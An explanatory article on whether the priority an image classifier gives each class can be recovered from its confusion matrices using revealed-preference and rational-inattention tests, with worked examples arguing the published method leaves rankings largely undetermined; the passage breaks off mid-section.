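# Can the priority an image classifier gives to each class be read from its outputs?

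## What a classifier outputs and what "priority" can mean

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "pneumonia". Most classifiers now in use are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic steps. The adjustable constants in those steps, called parameters, are set by training the network on pictures that people have already labelled. A network is rarely equally accurate on every class. It may recognise ships almost every time but confuse cats with dogs, and when a picture is ambiguous it may favour one label over the other.

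Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, treated a classifier's outputs as the choices of an economic agent. Using methods that economists developed to study human decisions, they computed a priority ranking from the outputs of trained networks. It ranks the classes by the weight the classifier appears to give to classifying each one correctly. Nobody had specified this ranking, and ordinary training does not produce one separately. The economists Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) took a rival approach in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*. They related the numerical scores that a network assigns to its labels to the importance that the training procedure had given each class. What either approach can establish depends on which of at least four meanings of "priority" is intended.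 Distinguishing these meanings requires knowing how a classifier arrives at a label.

### From an image to a label

Much of the work on class priorities uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes of equal size: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Erkek, Balci and Halay (2026), in *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset*, describe every step from pixels to label for this collection. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour intensities between 0 and 255, so a picture enters the network as 3,072 numbers. Their network is convolutional, meaning its early layers slide small grids of parameters across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges and colour changes. Later layers combine these patterns into larger ones. The last layer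 outputs one raw score per class, which can be positive or negative and of any size.

A formula known as the softmax turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If s_k is the raw score for class k, the confidence score for that class is

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_10)].

A smaller network with three classes might give a picture raw scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. The softmax converts these into confidence scores of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The program then normally outputs the label with the highest confidence score, here "cat".

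That final step is a convention, and whoever runs the classifier can replace it without changing the network. A hospital could have its software output "pneumonia" whenever the score for pneumonia exceeds 0.1, even when "no pneumonia" has the higher score. Charles Elkan observed in 2001 that it can be rational to act as if one class were the true one while another is more probable, because some mistakes are worse than others. So a classifier has two kinds of output, scores and labels, and people choose the rule that turns scores into labels.

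### The loss function and class weights

Before training, the parameters are random and so are the scores. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the scores, using a loss function, a formula that measures how bad the current scores are (University of Washington, *Lecture 3*). Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss (lecture note *Machine Learning*, 2025). For a single picture it equals −log p, where p is the confidence score of the true class. In the example above, the loss is −log 0.665, or about 0.41, if the picture shows a cat, and −log 0.090, or about 2.41, if it shows a frog.

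The training program computes the average loss over a small batch of pictures, works out which direction to move each parameter to reduce that loss, and moves each one a little in that direction. It then takes the next batch. Erkek and colleagues used batches of 128 pictures and went through their training pictures ten times. With the cross-entropy loss, the correction to each raw score is proportional to the gap between the confidence score and the right answer (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). For the cat picture, the correction raises the cat score in proportion to 0.335 and lowers the dog and frog scores in proportion to 0.245 and 0.090.

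This procedure counts every picture equally, so it doesn't treat cats as more important than dogs. An engineer can change this by adding class weights, numbers in the loss that make errors on one class count more than errors on another. The loss for a picture of class y becomes −w_y log p_y, where w_y is the weight of that class. With a weight of 3 on cats and 1 on every other class, the loss for the cat picture triples, and so do all the corrections it produces.

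Caplin and colleagues explain that engineers give a class extra weight in the loss for two reasons. The class may be so rare that errors on it barely affect an unweighted loss, or those errors may have especially serious consequences in practice. Both reasons apply to a pneumonia detector trained with a weight of about 99 to 1 in favour of the disease.

### Counting the errors

The standard record of a trained classifier's mistakes is the confusion matrix, a table that shows how often the classifier assigns each label to images of each true class. Suppose someone tests a network on 100 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs and gets the following result.

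| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Dog | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The rows show the accuracy on each class, which is 90% for cats and 70% for dogs. The columns show how often each label is right. Of the 120 pictures labelled "cat", 90 show cats, so that label is right 75% of the time. The label "dog" is right for 70 of 80 pictures, or 87.5%. The network's "dog" labels are therefore more reliable than its "cat" labels, even though it is more accurate on cats.

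The figures in the columns depend on how common the two animals are. The share of each class among the pictures is its class frequency, also known as the prior, because it is the probability one would assign to the class before looking at the picture. The posterior probability is the probability of the class after taking the picture, or some output computed from it, into account. Bayes' rule connects the two:

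P(cat | label "cat") = P(label "cat" | cat) × P(cat) / P(label "cat").

In the table the prior of cat is 0.5, and the rule gives a posterior of 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.75. If we use the same network where dogs are nine times as common as cats, the prior of cat drops to 0.1 and the share of pictures labelled "cat" becomes 0.09 + 0.27 = 0.36. The posterior falls to 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25, so three out of four "cat" labels are wrong.

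Whether confidence scores, which look like posterior probabilities, can be read as such has to be tested empirically. Calibration is the agreement between confidence scores and the observed frequency of the class. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days. If the forecaster is well calibrated, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Caplin and colleagues call a classifier's scores calibrated if, for every label and every score *a* that occurs, the label is correct for a fraction *a* of the pictures that received that score.

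Good calibration does not guarantee that a classifier recognises every class. Pavlovic describes a data set of seven cats, two dogs and one toad, and a classifier that outputs "cat" every time with an average confidence of 0.7. Its calibration error is zero by the most widely used measure, although it gets both dogs and the toad wrong. Calibration can also get worse while accuracy barely changes. Erkek and colleagues found that accuracy on pictures held back from training was 73.7% after the fifth pass and 73.6% after the tenth, but the loss on those pictures rose from 0.77 to 1.13. They attribute the rise to excessive confidence in wrong labels. They trained the network only once and inferred the change in calibration from the loss, so the size of the effect may not be typical. The result still matters for any method that relies on the scores, because they can change while the predicted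 labels stay almost the same.

### Four meanings of "priority"

When someone says that a network gives priority to cats, they may mean that the training loss had a larger class weight for cats. Anyone with access to the training code can look this up.

A claim about priority may instead concern an inferred utility function. In economics, a utility function gives the value of each outcome to a chooser; for a classifier, it gives the value of predicting label a when the true class is x. The method of revealed preference infers this function from observed choices by assuming that the chooser maximises it. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy treat the true class as the state of the world and the predicted label as the action, then look for utilities under which the network's labels would be the best available choices. One class then has priority over another if labelling it correctly has higher utility.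 For one of their networks, the inferred utility of correctly labelling a truck was about a hundred times that of correctly labelling a ship.

Someone who says that a network prioritizes cats over dogs often means only that it classifies a larger share of cats than of dogs correctly. They may instead mean that it tends to default to "cat" when the evidence is divided.

With two equally common classes, the last two of these, accuracy and over-prediction, are hard to separate, because any network that is more accurate on cats than on dogs must also output "cat" too often. In the table, it outputs "cat" 120 times for 100 cats. A third class can show the difference. Suppose we add 100 frogs, of which the network labels 95 "frog" and 5 "cat", and it never labels a cat or a dog "frog". Frogs now have the highest accuracy, but the network outputs "frog" only 95 times for 100 frogs and "cat" 125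 times for 100 cats. Over-prediction is still only a rough sign of a default answer, because a confusion matrix doesn't separate clear pictures from doubtful ones. The 30 mislabelled dogs might have scores near 0.5, which would mean that the network favours "cat" when it is uncertain, or they might belong to a few small breeds that it takes for cats with a confidence of 0.99.

The table does not show whether the loss weighted cats more, because a network trained with equal class weights could also be more accurate on cats and over-predict them. Suppose a network can tell only whether the animal in each picture looks catlike or doglike, and that 90 of the 100 cats and 30 of the 100 dogs look catlike. The posterior probability of cat is then 0.75 among the 120 catlike pictures, and the posterior probability of dog is 0.875 among the 80 doglike ones. With equal class weights and perfect calibration,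 the network would report these probabilities as its scores, output the more probable label each time, and reproduce the table exactly. The asymmetry would arise entirely because 30 dogs look catlike and only 10 cats look doglike.

Now suppose that the loss counts errors on dogs twice and errors on cats once, and that the network still extracts the same coarse fact. For a catlike picture, the evidence for cat counts 0.75 and the evidence for dog counts 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The score for cat that minimises the weighted loss is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6, so the label is still "cat". For a doglike picture, the score for dog rises from 0.875 to about 0.93, and the label is still "dog". The confusion matrix is therefore the same as before, 90 and 10, 30 and 70. The loss gives dogs more weight, yet the network is more accurate on cats and outputs "cat" too often. An observer could not infer the network's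 utility function from this table alone, because the table is consistent both with equal utilities for the two animals and with utilities that favour dogs. But the cat score on catlike pictures did change, from 0.75 to 0.6, so a method that uses scores may detect differences that a method limited to labels cannot.

A lean towards cats can have other sources. If the training set had contained three cats for every dog, the cats would have contributed three times as much to the total loss as the dogs, much as if each cat had carried a weight of 3. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) show in *Misaligned by Design* that changing class frequencies and changing class weights alter the ideal scores by the same formula. The lean could also come from the rule that converts scores into labels, if someone had set it to output "cat" for any cat score above 0.3.

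### Why infer a ranking at all

One reason to infer a classifier's priorities from its behaviour, rather than read the class weights in its code, is that outsiders often cannot see the code. A hospital buying diagnostic software, or a regulator assessing it, may be able to run the program on test images without learning how the vendor weighted a missed disease against a false alarm.

The other reason, which applies even to the people who wrote the code, is that a weight in the loss may not have the effect they intended. Autor and colleagues found cases in which networks trained with class weights did worse, even when scored with those weights, than networks trained without them and adjusted afterwards. They distinguish a model's actual objective, which its designers wrote into the loss, from its behavioural objective, which an analyst would estimate from its predictions. The two may match,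 but someone has to check. When the designers set no weights, as is common with a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10, any ranking has to be inferred from the model's behaviour.

Whether a priority ranking can be recovered from a classifier's outputs is therefore a separate question from whether that ranking is identified. Economists call a ranking identified when no other ranking fits the data equally well. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy note that their test returns a set of utility functions that all explain the observed labels equally well.

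The second question is what a recovered ranking would show. It might only be part of an as-if model, which reproduces a system's behaviour without any claim that the model's parts exist inside the system. Autor and colleagues describe their account of machine learning this way, and say that a network need not go through the steps they attribute to it. A much stronger reading is that the ranking is evidence of a learned objective, a goal represented inside the trained network that guides its outputs and may differ from the training loss. A utility function could fit the labels perfectly under either reading.

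## Treating a classifier as an agent with preferences

Economists first developed revealed preference to study shopping. Suppose a shopper buys basket A in a week when basket B would have cost less, and buys basket B in another week when basket A would have cost less. If the shopper always prefers having more to having less, no utility function explains both purchases, because one implies that A is better and the other implies that B is. Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982 studied general conditions of this kind for any finite list of purchases. A utility function that explains all the purchases exists if and only if they satisfy these conditions.

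This reasoning assumes that shoppers know what they are buying. Someone who keeps picking up decaffeinated coffee by mistake would appear to like it. Similarly, a classifier could label a dog "cat" because it has a low utility for recognising dogs or because it has poor evidence about which animal is in the picture. To tell these explanations apart, we need a model of choice under imperfect information.

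### Information at a price

Christopher Sims introduced such a model, rational inattention, in papers of 1998 and 2003. An agent decides how much to find out before acting. Better information leads to better choices, but it has a cost, so it can be rational to stay partly ignorant and make some mistakes. Sims took his measure of cost from information theory. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals −(p_1 log p_1 + p_2 log p_2 + …) for probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally probable. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2017), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, write the cost as

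information cost = κ × (entropy of the prior − average entropy of the posteriors),

where κ is the price of a unit of information.

In the cat-and-dog confusion matrix, the network labelled 90 of 100 cats and 70 of 100 dogs correctly. Before anyone sees a label, the two animals are equally probable and the entropy is 0.693. After the label "cat", the probabilities of cat and dog are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.562. After "dog", they are 0.125 and 0.875, and the entropy is 0.377. The network outputs "cat" 60% of the time, so the average entropy after a label is 0.488. This is 0.205 lower than before the label, so the information cost is 0.205κ. Perfect classification would reduce the entropy to zero, at a cost of 0.693κ.

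Caplin, Dean and Leahy point out that this formula makes all states equally easy to tell apart, and that experiments on people contradict it. It also seems unsuited to images, since it would make cats as easy to tell from dogs as from trucks. The tests that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy borrowed avoid the problem because they don't assume a particular cost formula.

### Testing people who see imperfectly

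In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2011) asked what we can infer from a person's choices when we can't observe what the person perceived. In their simplest case, a person chooses between two places, such as the left and right of a screen, each holding a different prize. Suppose the better prize is on the left half the time. The person picks the left 90% of the time when the better prize is there, and 70% of the time when it is on the right. So when the better prize is on the right, the person usually takes the worse one, which looks like a reversal of preference.

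This person's choices fit someone who wants the better prize, has only a vague impression of where it is, and knows from experience how far to trust that impression. The better prize is on the left in 56% of the cases where the person picks the left (0.9/1.6), and on the right in 75% of the cases where the person picks the right (0.3/0.4). The person would therefore win the better prize less often by switching all the left choices to the right, or all the right choices to the left.

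The same percentages would fail the test if the better prize were on the left 80% of the time. When the person chose the right side, the better prize would be there in only 43% of cases, so they would do better by always choosing the left. Assuming that the person prefers the other prize doesn't help, because they could then do better by switching their left choices to the right. In the published article of the same name, Caplin and Martin (2015) write that an observer can recognize a well-behaved but imperfectly informed chooser by the fact that switching wholesale from one action to another would not raise the chooser's utility.

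That test takes the person's information as given. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) develops a test for whether a pattern of apparent mistakes could result from rationally weighing the benefits of information against the cost of acquiring it.

Both tests require an observer who knows more than the chooser. In an example from Caplin, Dean and Leahy, shoppers may be unsure whether a price includes sales tax, but the economist studying them knows. The observer records how often the chooser takes each action in each true state. For a classifier tested on labelled pictures, that record is the confusion matrix.

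### Fitting the model to a classifier

In Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's model, the true class is the state of the world, and the predicted label is the action. Between them is a signal that the analyst never observes, which represents the features the network has learned to extract. The probabilities p(signal | true class) describe how informative the signal is. The information cost represents the difficulty of learning features that good, including the computing resources used in training.

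In the model, the agent then solves two nested problems. Given a signal, the agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior probability of each class x and picks the label a with the highest expected utility, Σ_x p(x | signal) u(x, a), where u is the utility function. Given that it will choose labels this way, the agent picks the table of signal probabilities that maximizes expected utility minus information cost.

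The signal's distribution depends only on the picture's class, so it is the same for a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one. The model can therefore account for a network's confusion matrix, but not for the label the network gives a particular picture. The 2024 journal version, *Interpretable Deep Image Classification using Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization* by Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Jain, outlines how one might predict individual labels by replacing the class with features of the image, and leaves this to future research.

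They compile the matrix by averaging the confidence scores over all test pictures of a class, rather than by counting labels, so a dog with scores of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog" adds 0.6 to one cell and 0.4 to the other. This can change the matrix considerably. For the calibrated network that could tell only catlike animals from doglike ones, counting labels gives accuracies of 90% and 70%, but the average score for the correct class is 0.6875 for both animals, so the asymmetry disappears. Averaging describes an agent that picks labels at random in proportion to its scores, whereas the program prints the label with the highest score. The examples below count labels.

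### The no-improving-switches condition

Caplin and Martin's test carries over directly. Take all the pictures to which a network gives label a, and imagine replacing that label by b on every one of them. The no-improving-switches condition (NIAS) requires that this never raises expected utility. For every pair of labels a and b,

Σ_x p(x | a) u(x, a) ≥ Σ_x p(x | a) u(x, b),

where p(x | a) is the posterior probability of class x given label a. It comes from the column of the confusion matrix for that label.

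Suppose every correct label has utility 1 and every wrong label has utility 0. Keeping the label "cat" then yields an expected utility of 0.75, the share of "cat" labels that are right, while changing every "cat" label to "dog" would yield 0.25. Keeping the label "dog" yields 0.875, and changing it to "cat" would yield 0.125. Neither change raises expected utility, so equal utilities satisfy the condition. With these utilities, the condition requires the class that matches the label to be the most common one in every column.

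Unequal utilities can also satisfy the condition. If correctly labelling a dog has utility 2 and correctly labelling a cat has utility 1, keeping the label "cat" yields an expected utility of 0.75, while switching to "dog" yields 0.5. If correctly labelling a dog has utility 4 instead, switching yields 1.0 and the condition fails. The confusion matrix therefore rules out some utility functions.

Which utilities this rules out depends on how common the classes are. If dogs are nine times as common as cats, three out of four of the network's "cat" labels are wrong. With equal utilities, changing every "cat" label to "dog" would raise expected utility on those images from 0.25 to 0.75, so an analyst would have to conclude that correctly labelling a cat is worth at least three times as much as correctly labelling a dog. The network hasn't changed, so this apparent priority for cats comes entirely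 from the make-up of the test set. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each class, so this doesn't distort Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's results, but it would matter for a pneumonia detector that a hospital tests on its own patients.

An analyst can apply this test without seeing the signals, because the posterior in the "cat" column is an average over all the signals that lead the classifier to answer "cat". If "cat" is the best label after each of those signals, it is also at least as good as any other label on average across them. If the test fails, "cat" was not the best label after at least one of them.

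### The no-improving-cycles condition

The second requirement compares the information that different networks use. Suppose network A has the confusion matrix above. Network B has had less training and classifies 60 of 100 cats and 60 of 100 dogs correctly. With a utility of 1 for every correct label, the expected utility is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, so B would apparently do better with A's information. The model can account for B not using that information only if it is harder to acquire.

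In general, let V_k(j) be the expected utility that agent k would get from network j's information if it made the best use of it. "Best use" means that agent k can relabel. For each label that network j outputs, it substitutes whichever label its own utility function favours:

V_k(j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_x p_j(x, a) u_k(x, b).

Here p_j(x, a) is the share of all test pictures that have true class x and receive label a from network j, and u_k is the utility function of agent k. If c_k and c_j are the costs of the two networks' information, the no-improving-cycles condition (NIAC) requires for every pair of networks that

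V_k(k) − c_k ≥ V_k(j) − c_j.

For A, this means that 0.8 − c_A must be at least 0.6 − c_B, so A's information can cost at most 0.2 more than B's. For B, 0.6 − c_B must be at least 0.8 − c_A, so A's information must cost at least 0.2 more. The difference must therefore be exactly 0.2. If the utility of every correct label is 0.5 for B, the difference can be between 0.1 and 0.2. Under the model, B is then less accurate partly because it gains less from a correct label.

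Some proposed preferences can be ruled out whatever the information costs. Suppose there are four equally common classes and two networks. Network C always tells cats from dogs but has to guess between ships and trucks, and network D does the reverse. An analyst proposes that C gets a utility of 1 for each ship or truck it labels correctly and nothing for cats and dogs, and that D gets the opposite. Each agent then averages 0.25 with its own information and would average 0.5 with the other's. C's choice of information is optimal only if D's information costs at least 0.25 more than C's, and D's choice is optimal only if C's information costs at least 0.25 more than D's. No pair of costs meets both conditions, so the proposal fails.

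Adding the two inequalities cancels the costs and leaves the requirement that exchanging information must not raise the agents' total expected utility. The same holds for longer chains, called "cycles" because A takes B's information, B takes E's and E takes A's. Caplin and Dean stated their condition in this form, without costs, and Pattanayak and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent.

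The cost term matters a lot here. In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) developed a test for learners that have a fixed set of possible ways to learn and can redirect their attention but not increase it. Data fit that model only if the learner could not do better by switching its actions or attention. If we treated A and B as such learners with access to the same ways of learning, and gave every correct label a utility of 1, B would fail the test. It could gain 0.2 by using A's information, and no difference in cost would justify using its own instead.

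### When a rationalising model exists

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's central theorem extends Caplin and Dean's. They prove that each network's confusion matrix could have come from a rationally inattentive agent, with the same information cost function for all the networks, if and only if some set of utilities and costs satisfies both sets of inequalities. Finding such a set is a standard computing task. With 20 networks and ten classes, there are 1,800 no-improving-switches and 380 no-improving-cycles inequalities. Each network has 100 unknown utilities and one unknown cost, which makes 2,020 unknowns in total.

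One direction of the proof shows that rational agents would satisfy the inequalities. The averaging argument above covers the no-improving-switches condition. The other condition is harder to show because the analyst sees only another network's labels, while the model compares the underlying signals. In the online appendix to their article, Caplin and Dean prove that any information consistent with an agent's choices is at least as informative as what those choices reveal. So an agent with nothing to gain from another network's signals has nothing to gain from that network's labels either.

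The other direction starts from utilities and costs that satisfy the inequalities and constructs the agents. The predicted label itself serves as the signal. The construction then needs a cost for every conceivable quality of information, including qualities that no observed network has. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy set the cost of information α to

C(α) = max_k [c_k + V_k(α) − V_k(k)],

the smallest amount that leaves no agent with a reason to prefer α to its own information. In the example of A and B with equal utilities, let their information cost 0.3 and 0.1. Perfect classification has an expected utility of 1. The formula gives it a cost of 0.5, so its net value is 0.5, exactly what each agent already gets.

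Comparing a few networks can show that each agent's information is the best of all possible kinds because the cost function can take whatever shape makes this true. 0.5 is just the number that keeps the model consistent, and none of the resulting figures measure computing time or anything else in training.

Taken literally, the theorem's inequalities always have a solution, so no set of confusion matrices could fail them. A table of utilities with 0 in every cell satisfies every inequality if all the costs are also 0, because no label is then better than any other. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy mention this solution and place it at the edge of the permitted set, since their procedure requires positive numbers. But that requirement doesn't exclude a table with 0.5 in every cell, which also satisfies the inequalities as long as all the networks have the same cost.

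Caplin and Martin addressed this problem by requiring at least one comparison to be strict, so that some action is strictly better than another. This requirement can still be weak, since in their two-prize case with equal chances it rules out only choices unrelated to where the prizes are. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy instead measure the margin by which a solution satisfies the inequalities, and report a comfortable margin for their networks.

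### Several networks, many answers

With a single network, the no-improving-cycles condition holds automatically because there is no other network to compare it with. The no-improving-switches condition still excludes some utilities, but nothing tests whether the information was worth its cost. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compare this to drawing a line through one point, which can be done in infinitely many ways. In this analogy, each additional network adds another point.

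The comparison works only because all agents in the model share one information cost function. If each had its own, the analyst could explain any difference between two networks by assigning them different information costs. The assumption is natural in economics, where the same person can face several tasks with different rewards. In Caplin and Dean's theorem the rewards are also known and only the costs have to be inferred, whereas a classifier's utilities are unknown, so the analyst has to infer both. In the version of the model where each network has its own utility function, every additional network adds 101 unknowns along with its inequalities.

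The conditions are inequalities, so they usually allow a range of utilities. In the cat-and-dog example, utilities of 1 and 2 for dogs both satisfied the conditions when the utility for cats was 1. Some of this range comes from the choice of units. Doubling all utilities and costs does not change any comparison. Adding a constant to the utility of every label for cat pictures doesn't either, because the agent cannot affect whether a picture shows a cat.

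The ratios between utilities carry some information. In the example, utilities of 1 for cats and 2 for dogs pass, but their squares, 1 and 4, fail. Pattanayak and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that any non-negative increasing function of a valid utility is also valid. That is true of choices between outcomes that are certain, but not of this model. Even so, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy say that the set of solutions would shrink to a single point only as the number of networks grew without limit.

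### Separate utilities or a shared one

So far each network has had its own utility function. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also present a version in which all the networks share one. What distinguishes them is cost sensitivity, a number λ_k that says how heavily information costs weigh for network k. The agent now maximises expected utility minus λ_k times the information cost, and the no-improving-cycles condition becomes

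V(k) − λ_k c_k ≥ V(j) − λ_k c_j,

where V(k) is the expected utility of network k's labels under the shared function. The no-improving-switches condition stays the same, except that a single table of utilities has to satisfy it for every network at once. With 20 networks and ten classes, the unknowns fall from 2,020 to 140, and the number of inequalities doesn't change.

With separate utilities, network B may be less accurate than network A because correct labels are worth less to it. With a shared utility function, correct labels are worth the same to both, and B is less accurate because costs weigh more heavily for it. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy mainly compared networks that differed only in how long they had trained, not in their stakes, so the shared version seems the better match for those networks. They also derive their published ranking of classes from the shared version, although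 they find that separate utilities fit the data by a wider margin.

They don't discuss a drawback of a shared utility function: the no-improving-cycles condition then doesn't rule out any utility function. Suppose some table of utilities satisfies the no-improving-switches condition for every network. If every cost sensitivity is 1 and the cost of each network's information equals the expected utility of its labels, every agent gets a net value of zero from its own information and from everyone else's. For A and B with equal utilities, these costs would be 0.8 and 0.6. No agent would then gain by switching to another's information, however many networks there are and whatever their confusion matrices. Anything we learn from the test about the ranking of classes must therefore come from the no-improving-switches condition.

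## How far the test narrows the ranking

The test that Pattanayak and colleagues apply to classifiers accepts every utility function that could explain the observed confusion matrices. Each of these functions ranks the classes, so a ranking is informative only if the test rejects most other rankings. The published inequalities imply that the test rejects no rankings for a reasonably accurate network. Pattanayak and colleagues do not report the bounds and derivations below.

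### Bounds on the value of a correct label

Suppose that wrong labels have a utility of zero. Each class then has a single number, the utility of labelling it correctly, written u(cat) or u(dog). This assumption favours the method because it leaves the fewest unknowns. It also matches the published ranking, which comes from utility functions that give value only to correct labels. Pattanayak and colleagues imposed the same restriction in later experiments with 80 classes to keep the computation manageable.

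In the cat-and-dog confusion matrix, the 120 pictures labelled "cat" include 90 cats and 30 dogs. The no-improving-switches condition says that changing these labels to "dog" must not raise expected utility, so 90 × u(cat) must be at least 30 × u(dog). The 80 pictures labelled "dog" include 70 dogs and 10 cats, so 70 × u(dog) must be at least 10 × u(cat). Together these give

30/90 ≤ u(cat)/u(dog) ≤ 70/10.

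The classifier may therefore give cats up to seven times the priority of dogs, or dogs up to three times the priority of cats. Every ratio in between fits the matrix equally well, so the matrix can't be used to determine which animal has the higher priority.

The same reasoning works for any two classes a and b. If N(x, a) is the number of pictures of class x that receive label a, then

N(b, a)/N(a, a) ≤ u(a)/u(b) ≤ N(b, b)/N(a, b).

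The lower limit depends on how many pictures of b the network mislabels as a, and the upper limit on how many pictures of a it mislabels as b. The fewer mistakes the network makes, the further apart the limits are. For a network that is equally accurate on cats and dogs, with equally many pictures of each, the limits are as follows.

| Accuracy on each animal | Lowest u(cat)/u(dog) | Highest u(cat)/u(dog) |
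|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The test narrows down the utilities less for better classifiers. The only network in the table whose utilities it determines exactly is the one that guesses. Guessing is optimal only if both labels have the same expected utility, which requires equal utilities when the two animals are equally common. It would be odd to call this a discovery about the network's priorities, since the network has learned nothing about either animal.

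The limits also depend on whether the analyst fills in the matrix by counting labels or, as Pattanayak and colleagues do, by averaging confidence scores. For the calibrated network that could tell only catlike animals from doglike ones, the average score for the correct class was 0.6875 for both animals. This limits the ratio to between 0.45 and 2.2, so "cats matter seven times as much" fails, although it passes when we count the same network's labels.

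If wrong labels can have value too, the test limits only how much the agent gains by being right. Suppose a cat picture has a utility of 1 when the label is correct and 0.9 when it is wrong, and a dog picture has utilities of 0.1 and 0. The gain from a correct label is 0.1 for both animals, so these utilities pass the test. But a correctly labelled cat has ten times the utility of a correctly labelled dog, which is outside the range above. An analyst can make this ratio as large as they like by raising both utilities for one class by the same amount.

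### Ten classes and every possible ranking

Equal utilities require only that the most common class among the pictures given each label is the class the label names. On a balanced test set, any network that gets more than half of every class right meets this requirement. Suppose there are 1,000 pictures of each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network labels more than 500 of the cats "cat". It also labels more than 500 of the dogs "dog", so fewer than 500 dogs can be labelled "cat", and the same limit applies to each of the other eight classes.

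In this situation equal utilities pass the test by a margin, so an analyst can change them slightly to produce any ranking of the ten classes and the table will still pass. All 3,628,800 rankings are therefore consistent with such a matrix. If the network classifies at least 90% of the images in every class correctly, the changes can be larger, because any table passes if its largest utility is at most nine times its smallest.

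High accuracy on a class doesn't mean its utility must be high either. In the example with 100 added frogs, 90 of the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and 5 show frogs, so a frog can be worth at most 18 times as much as a cat. There is no lower limit, because the label "frog" was never wrong. So a utility function under which frogs are worth next to nothing passes the test, although the network is more accurate on frogs than on cats or dogs.

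A utility function shared by several networks has to satisfy the limits from all of them. Network B, which labels 60% of each animal correctly, restricts the ratio to between 0.67 and 1.5. That range lies inside the one for network A, from the cat-and-dog matrix, so A doesn't narrow it further. In general, the least accurate networks narrow the range most. Pattanayak and colleagues tested groups of twenty networks that had gone through the training pictures between 10 and 200 times, and we expect the least trained of them to set most of the limits.

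### Comparing networks does not narrow the range

In the shared-utility version, costs equal to the networks' expected utilities satisfy the no-improving-cycles condition for any utility function. But they satisfy it only with equality, so a stricter test might exclude them. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Behavioral Economics Approach to Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, did require strict inequalities, adding about 0.0001 to each one to exclude a utility function of all zeros.

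A different choice of costs passes strictly. Let V(k) again be the expected utility of network k's labels under the shared utility function. Set the cost of its information to c_k = exp(V(k)) and its cost sensitivity to λ_k = exp(−V(k)). The condition for networks k and j is

V(k) − λ_k c_k ≥ V(j) − λ_k c_j.

On the left, λ_k c_k equals 1. On the right, λ_k c_j equals exp(V(j) − V(k)). If we write t for V(j) − V(k) and rearrange, the condition becomes

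exp(t) ≥ 1 + t.

The inequality e^t ≥ 1 + t holds for every number t, because the line 1 + t touches the exponential curve at t = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. The inequality is strict unless the two networks have the same expected utility. The argument does not depend on which classes have high utility. Therefore, any table that satisfies the no-improving-switches condition for every network also satisfies the second condition.

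With equal utilities, networks A and B have expected utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The formulas give information costs of 2.23 for A and 1.82 for B, and cost sensitivities of 0.45 and 0.55. A's net value is −0.2 with its own information and −0.219 with B's. B's is −0.4 with its own and −0.421 with A's, so neither gains by switching. We could make these values positive by lowering both information costs by the same amount, which wouldn't change the comparison because it depends only on the difference between the costs.

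The published procedure requires numbers between 0 and 1, and this limit may also apply to the costs and sensitivities. If so, we can meet it by changing the sensitivity to exp(m − V(k)) and the cost to exp(V(k) − m) − 1, where m is the lowest expected utility in the group, and adding a tiny constant to keep every cost above zero. These numbers stay in range if the expected utilities differ by less than about 0.69, which an analyst can ensure by scaling the utilities down. The published formula for reconstructing the cost function also applies the sensitivity to utility instead of to cost. On that reading, exp(V(k)) works for both the cost and the sensitivity.

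Requiring a wide margin on the inequalities doesn't narrow the ranking much. If network A has a higher expected utility than network B, A's information must have a higher cost, because otherwise B would do better with A's information. The extra cost offsets part of A's advantage, so the margin must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between the two most similar networks in the group. The margin reflects how much the networks differ, and two networks near the end of training may hardly differ.

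The version with separate utilities does not restrict rankings any more than the shared version does. If a shared table passes, we can give each network k its own copy, multiplied by exp(V(k)), and again set the cost of its information to exp(V(k)). By the same algebra, these utilities also pass, and every network keeps the original ranking.

Adding networks, which Pattanayak and colleagues expect to shrink the set of solutions, would help only if some of the new ones made more mistakes or different kinds of mistakes. If every network in the group gets at least 90% of each class right, a table in which trucks are worth nine times as much as ships passes the test, and so does one in which ships are worth nine times as much as trucks, however many networks are in the group.

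### Choosing one table from many

Pattanayak and colleagues acknowledge that their test returns a set of utility tables, and they call estimating a utility function an ill-posed problem. But to get a ranking, they select one "representative point", the table they call the sparsest. They find it by minimising the sum of the utilities while keeping the sum of the squared utilities fixed, a common way to find solutions with few non-zero numbers.

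This rule favours unequal utilities. The square of a sum equals the sum of the squares plus twice the products of all the pairs:

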